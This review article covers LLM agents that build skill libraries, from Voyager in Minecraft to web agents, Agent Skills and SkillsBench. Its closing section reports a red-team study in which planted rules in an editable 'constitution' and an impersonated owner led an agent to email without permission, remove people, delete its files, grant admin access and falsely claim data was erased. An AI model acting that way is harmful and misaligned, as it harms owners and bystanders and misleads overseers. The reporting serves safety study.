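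Voyager has three parts. An automatic curriculum chooses the next task, GPT-4 writes a program for it and revises the program based on what happened when it ran, and a skill library stores the programs that succeed.

### What the researchers supplied

Voyager receives a text description of the game instead of images. The description covers the character's inventory, health, hunger and position, the time of day, and the blocks and creatures nearby. To act, GPT-4 writes JavaScript that calls Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters. Wang and colleagues added simpler functions, including ones for exploring, crafting, smelting and fighting. For example, mineBlock(bot, "stone", 3) finds three blocks of stone, walks to them, digs them out and picks up the pieces. GPT-4 chooses the actions and their order, and the functions it calls handle movement and aim.

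The setup was also more forgiving than the normal game. A character that died came back nearby with all its possessions, and the software picked up the character's crafting table and furnace after each program. The curriculum left out building, placing, planting and trading, mostly because the agent could not see the result.

### Crafting a stone shovel

Voyager's curriculum is a GPT-4 prompt that includes the character's state and the tasks it has completed and failed. The overall goal in the prompt is to discover as many diverse things as possible, and the next task should be new but not too hard. Once the agent has completed 15 tasks, the prompt also includes questions and answers about the game, both written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 reasons about the character's progress and then writes one short task. If the character has some cobblestone and a crafting table but no sticks, the task might be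 "Craft 1 stone shovel".

A separate GPT-4 prompt turns the task into a program. In the paper's example, the first version tries to craft the shovel straight away, and the game returns a message that the shovel needs "2 more stick" and, to make those, two more planks. GPT-4 then rewrites the program to check for sticks and planks. If both are missing, the new version cuts an acacia log and makes planks, then sticks, then the shovel.

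Voyager sends JavaScript error messages back to GPT-4 in the same way. When one program tried to craft an "acacia axe", the error message showed that no such item existed, and GPT-4 changed it to a wooden axe.

After each run, Voyager uses a separate GPT-4 call as a critic, a step called self-verification. The critic reads the task and the character's state, judges whether the task is complete and, if it isn't, suggests what to do next. If the task is to get a shovel, the critic only has to check the inventory. GPT-4 gets up to four rounds per task. If the task is still incomplete after that, the curriculum records a failure and moves on, but may propose it again later.

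If the critic approves the program, GPT-3.5 describes it in at most six sentences. The software stores the program in a library under the embedding of that description. For a later task, such as crafting an iron shovel, GPT-3.5 writes general advice, which the software combines with the latest game messages. The software then compares the embedding of this combined text with those in the library and puts the five most similar programs into GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 can call them by name or borrow from their code. In a test of 309 lookups, the right skill came first 80.2% of the time and was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

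### Results after 160 iterations

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times for 160 iterations each, where an iteration is one round of writing and running a program. It collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63. They compared it with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, a popular open-source program that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them one by one. AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25 items, and the claim that Voyager collected 3.3 times as many comes from this comparison. Reflexion collected five items in each run, and ReAct never collected more than four.

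Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far, judging by the smallest circle that encloses each agent's path. The number of iterations each agent needed to reach each level of tool was:

| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 7 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 29 ± 11 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 | 94 ± 72 | 135 ± 103 | never |
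| ReAct and Reflexion | never | never | never | never |

The claim that Voyager reached key milestones "up to 15.3×" faster comes from the wooden level, where the ratio is 92 to 6. The 92 is an average of only three runs, with a spread of 72, so a fourth run could easily have changed the ratio a lot. The ratios for stone and iron are 8.5 and 6.4.

The AutoGPT figures also have two inconsistencies. According to the table, AutoGPT made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, but the list of items from its first run contains no tools. And if no run could last longer than 160 iterations, three runs averaging 135 could have a standard deviation of at most about 43, but the table gives 103. Both inconsistencies would be explained if the first run had continued past the limit. For example, two runs that reached the wooden level after about 50 iterations and one that took about 175 would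 give 92 ± 72. Voyager would then have been about eight times as fast as the two faster runs.

No existing LLM agent worked in Minecraft without changes, so Wang and colleagues adapted the three baselines. They describe these as their best effort to choose representative methods. They left out agents that play from the screen with a keyboard and mouse because Voyager's control library would have given it an unfair advantage. That was reasonable, but it meant that Voyager was compared only with baselines its own developers had adapted.

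The instructions also favoured Voyager. The baselines were told to "explore the world and get as many items as possible". Voyager's curriculum prompt had a similar goal, but also recommended looking for rare resources and upgrading tools with better materials, which is what the tool test measures. For the first few tasks, the prompt showed only the most useful parts of the inventory, such as logs, planks, sticks and pickaxes. AutoGPT's delay came almost entirely before its first wooden tool, and it needed only two more iterations on average to make a stone one, so it may not have been trying to make tools.

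Iteration counts also leave out some of the compute used. Voyager makes at least two GPT-4 calls per iteration, one for the program and one for the critic, plus calls for the curriculum, while AutoGPT has no critic. The comparison is therefore not matched for compute, although Voyager's lead is so large that it would probably remain if it were.

### What each part contributed

The tool test gives little support for the skill library. Without the library, Voyager was slightly slower to reach wooden tools, slightly faster to reach stone tools and eight iterations slower to reach iron tools. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none of three without it. If the library made no difference, a single success among the six runs would still come from a run with the library half the time. Wang and colleagues report that the agent without the library found few new items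 in the later stages, where stored skills should help most.

A better test of the library gave the agent four new tasks in a new world, starting with an empty inventory and a limit of 50 iterations. GPT-4 first divided each task into subgoals. These are the average numbers of iterations in successful runs, out of three runs each:

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without the library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
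|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (two runs) | 39 (one run) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 | 30 (one run) |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 | never |
| Compass | 18 | 26 | 30 (two runs) |

The library mainly saved time. Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs with the library and in 11 of 12 without it, but it needed about a third fewer iterations with the library. The average saving was about 11 iterations per task, so a library that took 160 iterations to build would save that many after about 15 similar tasks. The tasks also build on what Voyager had already practised. For instance, a compass needs iron, which Voyager had learned to mine and smelt.

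AutoGPT failed all 12 runs on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in physical settings, takes this as a sign that a library can remain useful without the agent that built it. The result shows that another agent can use the programs. But Voyager without a library did far better than AutoGPT with one, so the rest of Voyager's design mattered more than the library on these tasks.

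Replacing Voyager's automatic curriculum with a random one reduced the number of items collected by 93%, to about four. The random curriculum drew its tasks in random order from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so the task might be to get a diamond sword when the character had no wood. This shows that order matters in Minecraft, but almost any sensible order would have beaten a random one. A handwritten curriculum also collected fewer items than the automatic one, but it had only ten tasks, all leading to a diamond, so it was poorly suited to collecting many different items.

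Removing self-verification reduced the number of items by 73%, to about 17, close to AutoGPT's average of 19. AutoGPT has no critic either, and treats a subgoal as complete if the program runs without an error. Some of the drop comes from wasted time, because without a critic the agent used all four rounds on every task, even if the first program had worked. It could therefore attempt at most 40 tasks in 160 iterations. The ablation measures the combined value of knowing when to stop and having the critic's advice.

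Voyager also doesn't show that an LLM has to do the checking. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to avoid writing a test for every new task. But the curriculum mostly produces tasks such as "Craft 1 stone shovel", which a short program could check by counting the items before and after. That would be the kind of external check that helped models correct themselves in other experiments.

Voyager's performance also depended on which model wrote its programs. It found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4 ran the curriculum and the critic in both cases.

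### What "lifelong learning" left out

Wang and colleagues call Voyager a lifelong learning agent, meaning one that keeps gaining skills and building on old ones. They showed this over only 160 iterations. Their experiments don't show whether the skill library stays useful when it holds thousands of programs, many of them similar.

The Voyager paper also didn't measure how often the critic approved a program that hadn't worked. The one critic error it describes is a false rejection, in which the critic failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had killed a spider. But inferring a kill from the inventory could also produce false approvals. In one example in the critic's prompt, the task is to kill a zombie, and the correct verdict is success because the inventory contains rotten flesh, which zombies drop. If the flesh were left over from an earlier fight, a program that did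 nothing would pass.

A program that completes its task once can still be faulty. One of the five skills printed in the paper turns logs into planks. If the character has no logs, the program mines one but never updates the variable that records which kind of log the character has, so it tries to craft an undefined item and fails. The mistake has no effect when the inventory already contains a log, which was probably the case when the critic approved the program.

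Other printed skills are too narrow. GPT-4 was instructed to write generic, reusable functions, but it wrote one that smelts exactly five pieces of iron and another that catches exactly five fish. Voyager's algorithm adds successful programs to the library but has no step for finding faulty ones and repairing or deleting them. One skill's name ends in "V2", so the software could evidently save a second version, but only if the agent happened to write one.

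Finally, GPT-4 already knew a lot about Minecraft. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how LLM agents discover tools, divides the chance of learning a skill into three parts:

success = curiosity × recognition × efficiency

To get rotten flesh, for example, the agent has to meet a zombie, recognise that zombies drop flesh, and kill it. Suppose it meets a zombie 90% of the time and can kill one 80% of the time. An agent that already knows what zombies drop would succeed 72% of the time, compared with about 7% for an agent that would work this out only one time in ten. GPT-4 knew this from its training data, so the hardest part of a real discovery was already done. Wang and colleagues similarly call a Minecraft wiki optional because GPT-3.5 understands the game well, and suggest that outside documents would matter more in an unfamiliar domain.

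Wang and colleagues list cost, inaccuracies and hallucinations as Voyager's limitations. The agent sometimes got stuck and never produced a working program. The curriculum proposed items that don't exist in the game, such as a copper sword. GPT-4 also tried to use cobblestone as fuel and called functions that didn't exist. They expected better models and fine-tuning to solve these problems.

### Reruns with newer models

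Replacing GPT-4 with a newer model didn't make Voyager faster. Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, reran it with GPT-4o and only the prompt changes needed to make it work, stopping each run at 30 iterations. Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, ran it six times each with GPT-5-mini and the open model Qwen3-Coder-Next. These are the average numbers of iterations in the runs that reached each level:

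| Model | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 19 | 25 (two of three) | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 13 | 34 | 99 (two of six) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 9 | 24 | 60 (four of six) | 94 (one of six) |

The early results and the difficulty with diamonds both replicate well. Across all these models, Voyager made a diamond tool in four of 15 runs. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the original prompts suited GPT-4 better than GPT-4o. For example, GPT-4o returned verdicts in a format the software couldn't read. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next are also small or cheap models, so the table doesn't show how the best current models would perform.

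Shi and colleagues think the skill library causes the trouble. In their own system, when a task fails, an LLM traces the failure through the programs that ran and repairs the faulty ones. The software changes reliable skills less often, merges duplicates, and undoes a merge if recent tasks start to fail. With GPT-5-mini, this system made a diamond tool in all six runs, after 35 iterations on average. Without the repair step, it failed to make one in all three runs. If repairs made no difference, there would be a 1 in 84 chance that all three failures among these nine runs would occur in the group without repairs.

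This is much stronger evidence than Voyager's own ablation, and it concerns what Voyager lacked. But the repair step also received about 60 notes on Mineflayer and game tactics, so some of the benefit may come from better documentation. Removing most of the hints drawn from those notes hardly affected GPT-5-mini's diagnoses, but the basic facts stayed in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues had argued that a skill library reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a system loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Shi and colleagues tested this: after each new task, they had each agent repeat every task it had already mastered. Voyager's success rate on the old tasks fell quickly, while their own system's stayed high. A likely explanation is that, although stored programs don't change, Voyager writes a new program each time using whichever five skills the search returns, and the search can return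 different skills as the library grows.

With GPT-4, Voyager could write skills that built on earlier ones. Three of the programs printed in the 2023 paper call others, such as a smelting program that first calls one for crafting a furnace, though the paper doesn't report how often this happened. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost none of Voyager's skills called one another. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the library's design, which overstates the design's role given the GPT-4 examples.

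Cleaning up a finished skill library may not be enough. Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reorganise Voyager's 58 skills into 65 programs, including seven general ones. The reorganised library succeeded on 69% of attempts at a fixed series of tasks, compared with 85% for their own system. Those percentages match 11 out of 16 and 11 out of 13, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Ready-made skills and screenshots

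*ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave the agent a finished skill library instead of having it write its own. The library has 40 basic functions, compared with Voyager's 18, and 183 larger skills. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, some of the larger skills came from Voyager. Each skill checks whether its requirements are met and, if not, calls other skills to meet them. For example, if the character has no iron pickaxe, the program for mining a diamond first runs the program for crafting one.

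In 120 attempts, these programs always obtained a diamond within 15 minutes of play, and took 6.5 minutes on average. This shows how reliable a good library can be, and that Voyager's difficulty was in writing one. It doesn't measure learning, since people had already solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues also reran Voyager with GPT-4o-mini on 13 harder tasks, such as preparing for a fight with a skeleton. They estimated that GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars per experiment, so they didn't use it. Voyager succeeded in 24 of 39 attempts (62%), and an Odyssey agent running on an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the Minecraft wiki succeeded in 72 of 104 (69%). The success rates are similar, but Odyssey usually needed far fewer calls to its model. It averaged 10 calls to defeat one zombie, for example, while Voyager averaged 67. Without the library, the small model could hardly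 write a working program. Liu and colleagues also say that Odyssey matches Voyager with GPT-4, but they never ran that version.

After each program runs, VoyagerVision takes a screenshot from the character's position and adds it to the prompts for the curriculum, the programmer and the critic. Screenshots made little difference to gathering resources, but they let the agent check what it had built. In the original paper, Voyager built a house and a portal only when people acted as the critic or divided the job into steps.

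Smyth and Suglia asked for five structures, with ten attempts at each, half of them in a completely flat world. They then compared the critic's verdicts with the actual buildings:

| Structure | Approved by the critic | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 of 10 | 7 |
| Wall | 2 of 10 | 2 |
| Stairs | 6 of 10 | 6 |
| Portal | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| Pyramid | 4 of 10 | 2 |

The critic wrongly approved two of 20 buildings, both of them pyramids, one of the more complicated structures. The 2023 paper did not measure this error rate, though this result covers a different model and a different kind of task. Even a 10% error rate matters because wrongly approved skills stay in the library. The agent did twice as well in the flat world as on natural terrain, where it often failed to find a level place to build.

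Some failures came from a limit VoyagerVision inherited, which is that GPT-4o has to write the program for a whole structure before it sees any of the result, so it can't notice a misplaced block halfway through. The wording of the task probably mattered too, since the agent did better on the stairs, which the prompt described as three pillars of decreasing height, than on the wall, which had no such explanation.

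### Beating the game without a supplied curriculum

In October 2026, a team of four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed Minecraft by defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, 2026) gave the agents Mineflayer, a one-paragraph statement of the goal, and general instructions to check their results, build reusable tools and record lessons, but no curriculum or skill library. The agents wrote 2,783 programs over 27 hours and died 605 times. The model calls cost about $520 at list prices.

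The agents made something like a skill library anyway, keeping 42 helper functions available between programs. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and a function that works around it later appeared in 655 programs written by all four. Another helper, which stops code left running after a program times out, appeared in 1,519. Faldor and colleagues didn't run a team without these helpers, so they didn't measure the benefit of reuse.

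The run shows that LLM agents can pursue a goal in Minecraft for much longer than Voyager did. The agents had to recover from losses, since characters dropped their possessions when they died, and a monster's fireball once destroyed a pile of dropped items. They also dealt with false reports of success. In one case, an agent's program reported a result that hadn't happened, and the agent retracted the claim two minutes later. The game server recorded the final victory, so confirming it didn't depend on any model's judgement.

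It was a single run on Easy difficulty, so it gives little evidence of how often such a team would succeed. Mineflayer also reported things a human player can't see, such as blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state. Gemini, like GPT-4 in 2023, already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer. Faldor and colleagues write that the run tested whether an agent could turn that knowledge into working programs and teamwork, not whether it could play an unfamiliar game.

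## Whether stored skills help agents outside Minecraft

Voyager's library reduced the work needed for new tasks, but Voyager also had a critic and several tries at each task. An agent that writes its own skills always makes extra attempts and checks when writing them, and these can raise its score even if it never reuses a skill.

### Two maths systems that rarely reused anything

In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si counted how often two systems reused what they had learned. LEGO-Prover writes proofs for Isabelle, a proof checker, and stores lemmas (small proved statements) for later problems. TroVE answers maths questions by writing Python programs and stores helper functions. Both had been reported to be more accurate than systems without a library.

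LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas. In the published logs of 495 solved problems, 1,233 lemmas appeared in the final prompts, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions. Searching for the lemmas' names, which would also catch lightly edited copies, raised the count to six. The researchers then gave each problem its own database, so lemmas could not be shared between problems. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. Twelve problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the logs make a large one unlikely.

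TroVE writes 15 programs per question, five of which are supposed to use the library, and picks an answer by majority vote. In a rerun on 3,201 questions, it learned 15 functions and reused two of them in correct solutions, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice. When the researchers switched off the library but still had TroVE write 15 programs per question, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

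Most of the reported gains disappear when the baseline gets the same amount of compute. TroVE originally scored 22% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while its baseline scored 12%. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) gave the baseline 15 programs per question, the same number as TroVE, and the baseline's score rose to 24%.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, estimated that each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as one by a simpler system that writes the proof directly. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover scored 29.3% and the simpler system 23.1% when both had 50 attempts. At equal cost, the scores were 23.8% and 23.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

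Reuse may still help on other tasks. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions in MATH are too varied for reuse to help, and that standard Python libraries already cover what the questions have in common. Websites should be a better place to look for a benefit, because people often repeat the same procedures on them.

### Skills for using websites

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested a web agent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated sites that include a shop, a forum and a map. The agent works through the tasks in sequence and writes skills as it goes. For example, it can combine clicking on the search box, typing a product name and pressing Enter into a single function, search_product.

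The agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tests a skill before storing it:

1. An LLM judges whether the original attempt succeeded. If so, the model writes one or more functions based on it.
2. The model rewrites the attempt so that it calls the new functions, and the software deletes any ordinary actions after the last call. Otherwise a final step such as sending the answer "2" would make even a broken skill look successful.
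3. The software runs the shortened version from the start, and the agent has to finish the task from there.
4. The software stores the skills only if the LLM judges the task solved, the run used at least one new skill, and every call to a skill changed the page.

The plain agent solved 32.7% of the tasks, an agent that stored its skills as text solved 36.3%, and the agent that stored them as programs solved 40.4%. The paper's abstract reports the 7.7-point gain over the plain agent as a relative improvement of 23.5%. Storing skills as programs also cut the average number of steps from 5.6 to 5.0, and the reduction was larger on longer tasks. The agent with programs took four steps to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, the agent with text skills took 27, and the plain agent reached its 50-step limit without finishing.

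Checking the skills seems to have mattered more than storing them as programs. On the shopping site, the agent scored 32.6% with unverified text skills, the same as with no skills. It scored 39.0% with verified skills rewritten as text and 40.1% with verified skills it could call as programs.

The step counts leave out the model calls for judging, writing and testing skills, and the plain agent didn't get an equivalent number of extra calls, so the higher success rate doesn't come from a comparison at equal compute. But the skill-learning agent did reuse its skills, unlike the maths systems, and extra attempts don't easily explain a four-step solution. The skills were partly tied to one site. The search function also worked on the retailer Target's real website, but a function for sorting products failed because Target opens a sidebar where the simulated shop has a drop-down menu.

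### Skill files in commercial agents

Anthropic added skills to its commercial agents on 16 October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December, according to *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). An Agent Skill is a folder that contains a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The agent first reads the skill's name and one-line description, then opens the rest if the skill looks relevant. OpenAI's Codex and other agents now support skills.

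The main difference from Voyager's library is who writes and checks the skills. In Voyager, GPT-4 did both. Anthropic supplied some skills and let users write their own. Within two months, companies such as Figma, Stripe and Notion had also built some, according to Nordic APIs' *What Are Agent Skills?*. A skill requires only an instructions file, so an author can publish one that nobody has tested, or even a malicious one.

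Most skills are also written as prose rather than programs. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills by spring 2026, up from 37,000 in January, although some appear in more than one source. Of the 767,430 they could download, 60% were a single file. Skills averaged 6.2 out of 12 on the researchers' own quality scale.

### SkillsBench

To test whether such files help, Li, Liu and colleagues collected 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work. Most would take a specialist at least an hour. Each task came with skills that people wrote for that kind of problem, and reviewers rejected skills that gave away the solution. Automatic tests checked whether the agent succeeded. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent software three times per task, with and without the skills.

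The human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. (Some articles still cite the first version's figures, 24.3% and 40.6%, which covered seven combinations.) The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. Without a skill, agents asked to identify flooding from river measurements mostly improvised statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Success rose to 68.5% with a skill that named the method the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls it requires.

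These results are strong evidence that a good skill can help, but they overstate the benefit of a typical one, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and the skills came from the top quarter for quality. Even so, agents did slightly worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the skill prescribed a more complicated method than the task needed.

For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills. One session read the task and wrote the skills, with instructions not to solve the task. A new session then received the skills and attempted it. The success rates, in percent, were:

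| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

One likely reason for the difference is that an expert can add information the model doesn't have. A model that writes instructions for itself before trying the task has nothing new to put in them, and may write down a wrong guess as a fact. In a task about calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the self-written skill asserted that the coordinates were in millimetres. The next session trusted it, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (The researchers later changed the test to accept that reading of the units as well.)

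The experiment's design also put self-written skills at a disadvantage. The researchers read 12 records closely, and in ten of them, all from Codex or Gemini, the agent never opened the skills. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes took effort away from the task. Unopened skills explain why the score didn't rise, but not why it fell by 11 points, so much of the loss for Codex and Gemini is still unexplained.

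Self-written skills do better when they come from work that has already succeeded, as in the web study. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent scored 85.2% with skills it had created, 81.2% with human-created skills and 74.9% with none. But these scores cover only the 47 of 75 tasks for which the agent had created a skill.

In *Learning by Doing* (2026), the company Zep tested its own product, compiling skills only from runs that a verifier had confirmed. The skills raised the success rate in all 26 comparisons. In each comparison on a set of business tasks, 73 to 94 tasks succeeded only with skills and 14 to 32 only without them. The system is meant to spare agents from solving a task that another agent has already solved, so most of this evidence concerns repeating known work rather than handling new work.

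### Skills that agents maintain over many tasks

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a skill library helps agents beyond what experience alone does. They gave agents 100 related tasks in a row in each of five fields, with feedback after every task. Working through the sequence raised the average score in 13 of 15 cases, compared with starting afresh on each task.

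For two models and three fields, the researchers also ran agents that kept the earlier tasks and feedback in context but couldn't write skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents that started afresh averaged 0.469, those with only the history 0.585, and those that also kept a skill library 0.582. On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.321 when it started afresh and 0.857 with the history, whether or not it also had a library. Skills helped a little on tasks with fixed answers and usually hurt on open-ended ones. A library could still be useful once the history no longer fits in the context window, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer one before then.

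Weaker models seem to be worse at maintaining a skill library. GPT-4o stored more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex and used them less often. *SkillFlow* (2026) found the same pattern on another set of tasks. But a stronger model doesn't always gain more. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested four fairly small models on the SkillFlow tasks and found that refining stored experience added about ten points for one and two or less for the others.

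When an agent edits a skill, it can remove what made the skill useful. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models try to improve the SkillsBench skills 30 times in a row without testing them. The average success rate fell from 40.2% to 25.7%, and about half of the drop came with the first rewrite.

To see what had disappeared, the researchers had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic. After 30 rewrites, the expert's skill still contained 84% of its original items that appeared in all ten of the model's skills, but only 23% of those that appeared in none. The rewrites had mostly removed what the models would not have written themselves. Restoring the expert's unusual items recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost, twice as much as restoring the other missing material.

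Few developers would rewrite a skill 30 times without testing it, but a single untested edit is realistic. Guo and colleagues note that one product, Hermes Agent, by default edits skills without testing them.

**Stale skills.** A skill can also become wrong because the software it describes has changed. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, gave six agents the skills for an old version of a program and the official list of code changes, and asked them to update the skills. The test covered 105 releases from 57 projects, with a median of 92 outdated lines per release. The score combines finding the outdated lines with leaving the others alone:

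F₁ = 2 × (outdated lines changed) / (all outdated lines + all lines changed)

If 92 lines are outdated and an agent changes 100 lines, including 67 of the outdated ones, it scores 134/192, or about 70%. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored about that. GPT-5.4 caught more of the outdated lines but also changed many valid ones, and scored 58.8%. The weakest agent scored 29.9%. The researchers chose releases that they knew had made skills outdated, so the study doesn't show how often releases do this, and newer models may do better. But the agents were told that an update was needed, a warning they wouldn't get in ordinary use.

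**Retrieval errors.** SkillsBench supplied suitable skills for each task, but in real use an agent has to choose from all its installed skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that skills helped much less when agents had to search large collections for them. Adapting the retrieved skills to the task recovered much of the lost benefit, but only if the collection contained relevant skills. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the problem appears even in moderately sized libraries, and that organising skills into hierarchies only delays it.

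Stored skills can also make an agent fail tasks it would have completed without them. In a simulated household robotics test described in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, stored skills turned 58 of 300 attempts from failures into successes but caused 32 others to fail, a net gain of 26. An agent that could tell when to ignore its skills would have gained more than twice as much.

*Skill-V* (2026) tries to teach agents this by recording when each skill should apply. If a result contradicts that record, the system revises the skill and keeps the revision only if the evidence shows that nothing has got worse. On ALFWorld and WebShop, Skill-V outperformed earlier methods while keeping its library small. Both benchmarks score every attempt, so the system had the reliable feedback that Guo and colleagues deliberately withheld.

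## Safety of agents that keep memories, talk to each other and write code

The usual result of a stale or badly chosen skill is one failed task. If the agent has an email account, or can run commands on someone's computer, a similar mistake can harm people who have nothing to do with the task.

All four groups commented on safety in 2023, but none measured how often its system did harm. Park and colleagues worried about planted false memories and about people becoming emotionally attached to generative agents. They recommended that the agents disclose that they are computer programs and that platforms log inputs and outputs. CAMEL's developers generated a dataset of simulated malicious tasks, but the two chatbots had no tools to carry out a harmful plan and could only write about it. Shinn and colleagues advised others to run the programs that Reflexion writes in isolation, and suggested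 that people could monitor an agent's written notes. Wang and colleagues called Minecraft, where they tested Voyager, a harmless setting.

Voyager's mistakes in Minecraft were harmless, and a false memory in Smallville, the simulated town in Generative Agents, could affect only simulated characters, for example by sending one to the wrong party. Later researchers gave agents with similar components access to real accounts.

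### Six agents with email and a command line

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents that combined memory, conversation and code. The agents were built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an LLM to messaging apps, tools and stored files. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from anyone's personal files and on which it could run commands without restrictions. Each had an owner, an email account and access to Discord, a group-chat service where other people and agents could talk to it. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6.

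OpenClaw stores its memory in text files. One holds long-term memories, others are daily logs, and a search tool finds relevant passages by meaning. Before the software compresses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important. Other files contain the agent's personality and operating instructions, which go into the prompt at every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, so a conversation can change the rules the agent follows afterwards.

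Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave and found at least ten significant security breaches. Shapira and colleagues did not estimate failure rates, because one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. They also left some unsuccessful attacks out of the record, so nobody can calculate the rates afterwards. One agent, Ash, took part in seven of the 11 main cases, so much of the evidence concerns a single agent and model. Most of the agents' actions began with a request from a person. The agents rarely set themselves tasks, although the software let them schedule their own work.

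### Planted rules and lost warnings

In the case closest to the planted memories that Park and colleagues had worried about, a researcher who wasn't Ash's owner suggested that the two of them write a "constitution" of rules for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document and later added instructions to it.

When the researcher reminded Ash to check the constitution, Ash followed the new instructions. It tried to persuade other agents to shut down, sent emails without permission and removed people from the server, including members of the research team. It also shared the document with other agents, though nobody had told it to. Ash's link led to a text that an outsider could change at any time, and Ash treated each new version as its own rules, whereas reflections in Smallville pointed to memories that stayed the same.

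Another attack succeeded because Ash had too little memory. A researcher whose requests Ash had refused changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's ID had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions. There it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files, change its own name and give the impostor administrative access.

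A version of Ash without memory files couldn't have kept the link to the constitution, but it would have been just as easy to fool in the private channel. Shapira and colleagues didn't run such a version, so their study doesn't show whether memory made the agents less safe overall. The two cases suggest that memory's effect on safety depends on what the agent remembers and who can change those memories.

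Deleting a memory was also unreliable. Ash had named six researchers in a public post, and one of them demanded that it erase everything it had stored about them. Ash removed names, email addresses and research descriptions from its files and said that the record was gone. But the conversation was still in its context window, and in a separate chat Ash acknowledged knowing the researcher who had complained. A person who asks an agent to forget something can't rely on its claim to have done so, even when it has edited the right file.

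Ash made a similar false report about an email that contained a fictional password. The researcher who had sent the email asked Ash to delete it, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When pressed, Ash asked for confirmation and then reset its whole email program. It claimed that the password was deleted, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The reset also cut off Ash's access to its mail, which the owner had to set up again by hand.

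The agents in this study resisted most crude attacks but often gave in to those that resembled ordinary cooperation. One agent refused to pass on a disguised malicious broadcast to other agents and rejected more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. An agent named Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when the same person asked for the full email that contained the number, it sent everything, including bank and medical details.

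### What agents pass on to each other

Agents that talk can also teach each other. With human help, Doug had learned to download research papers, and a researcher prompted it to explain the method to Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. The two exchanged error reports and alternatives until Mira found an address that worked. On another occasion, one of them warned that the other had fallen for a researcher's manipulation, and they agreed on a safety policy.

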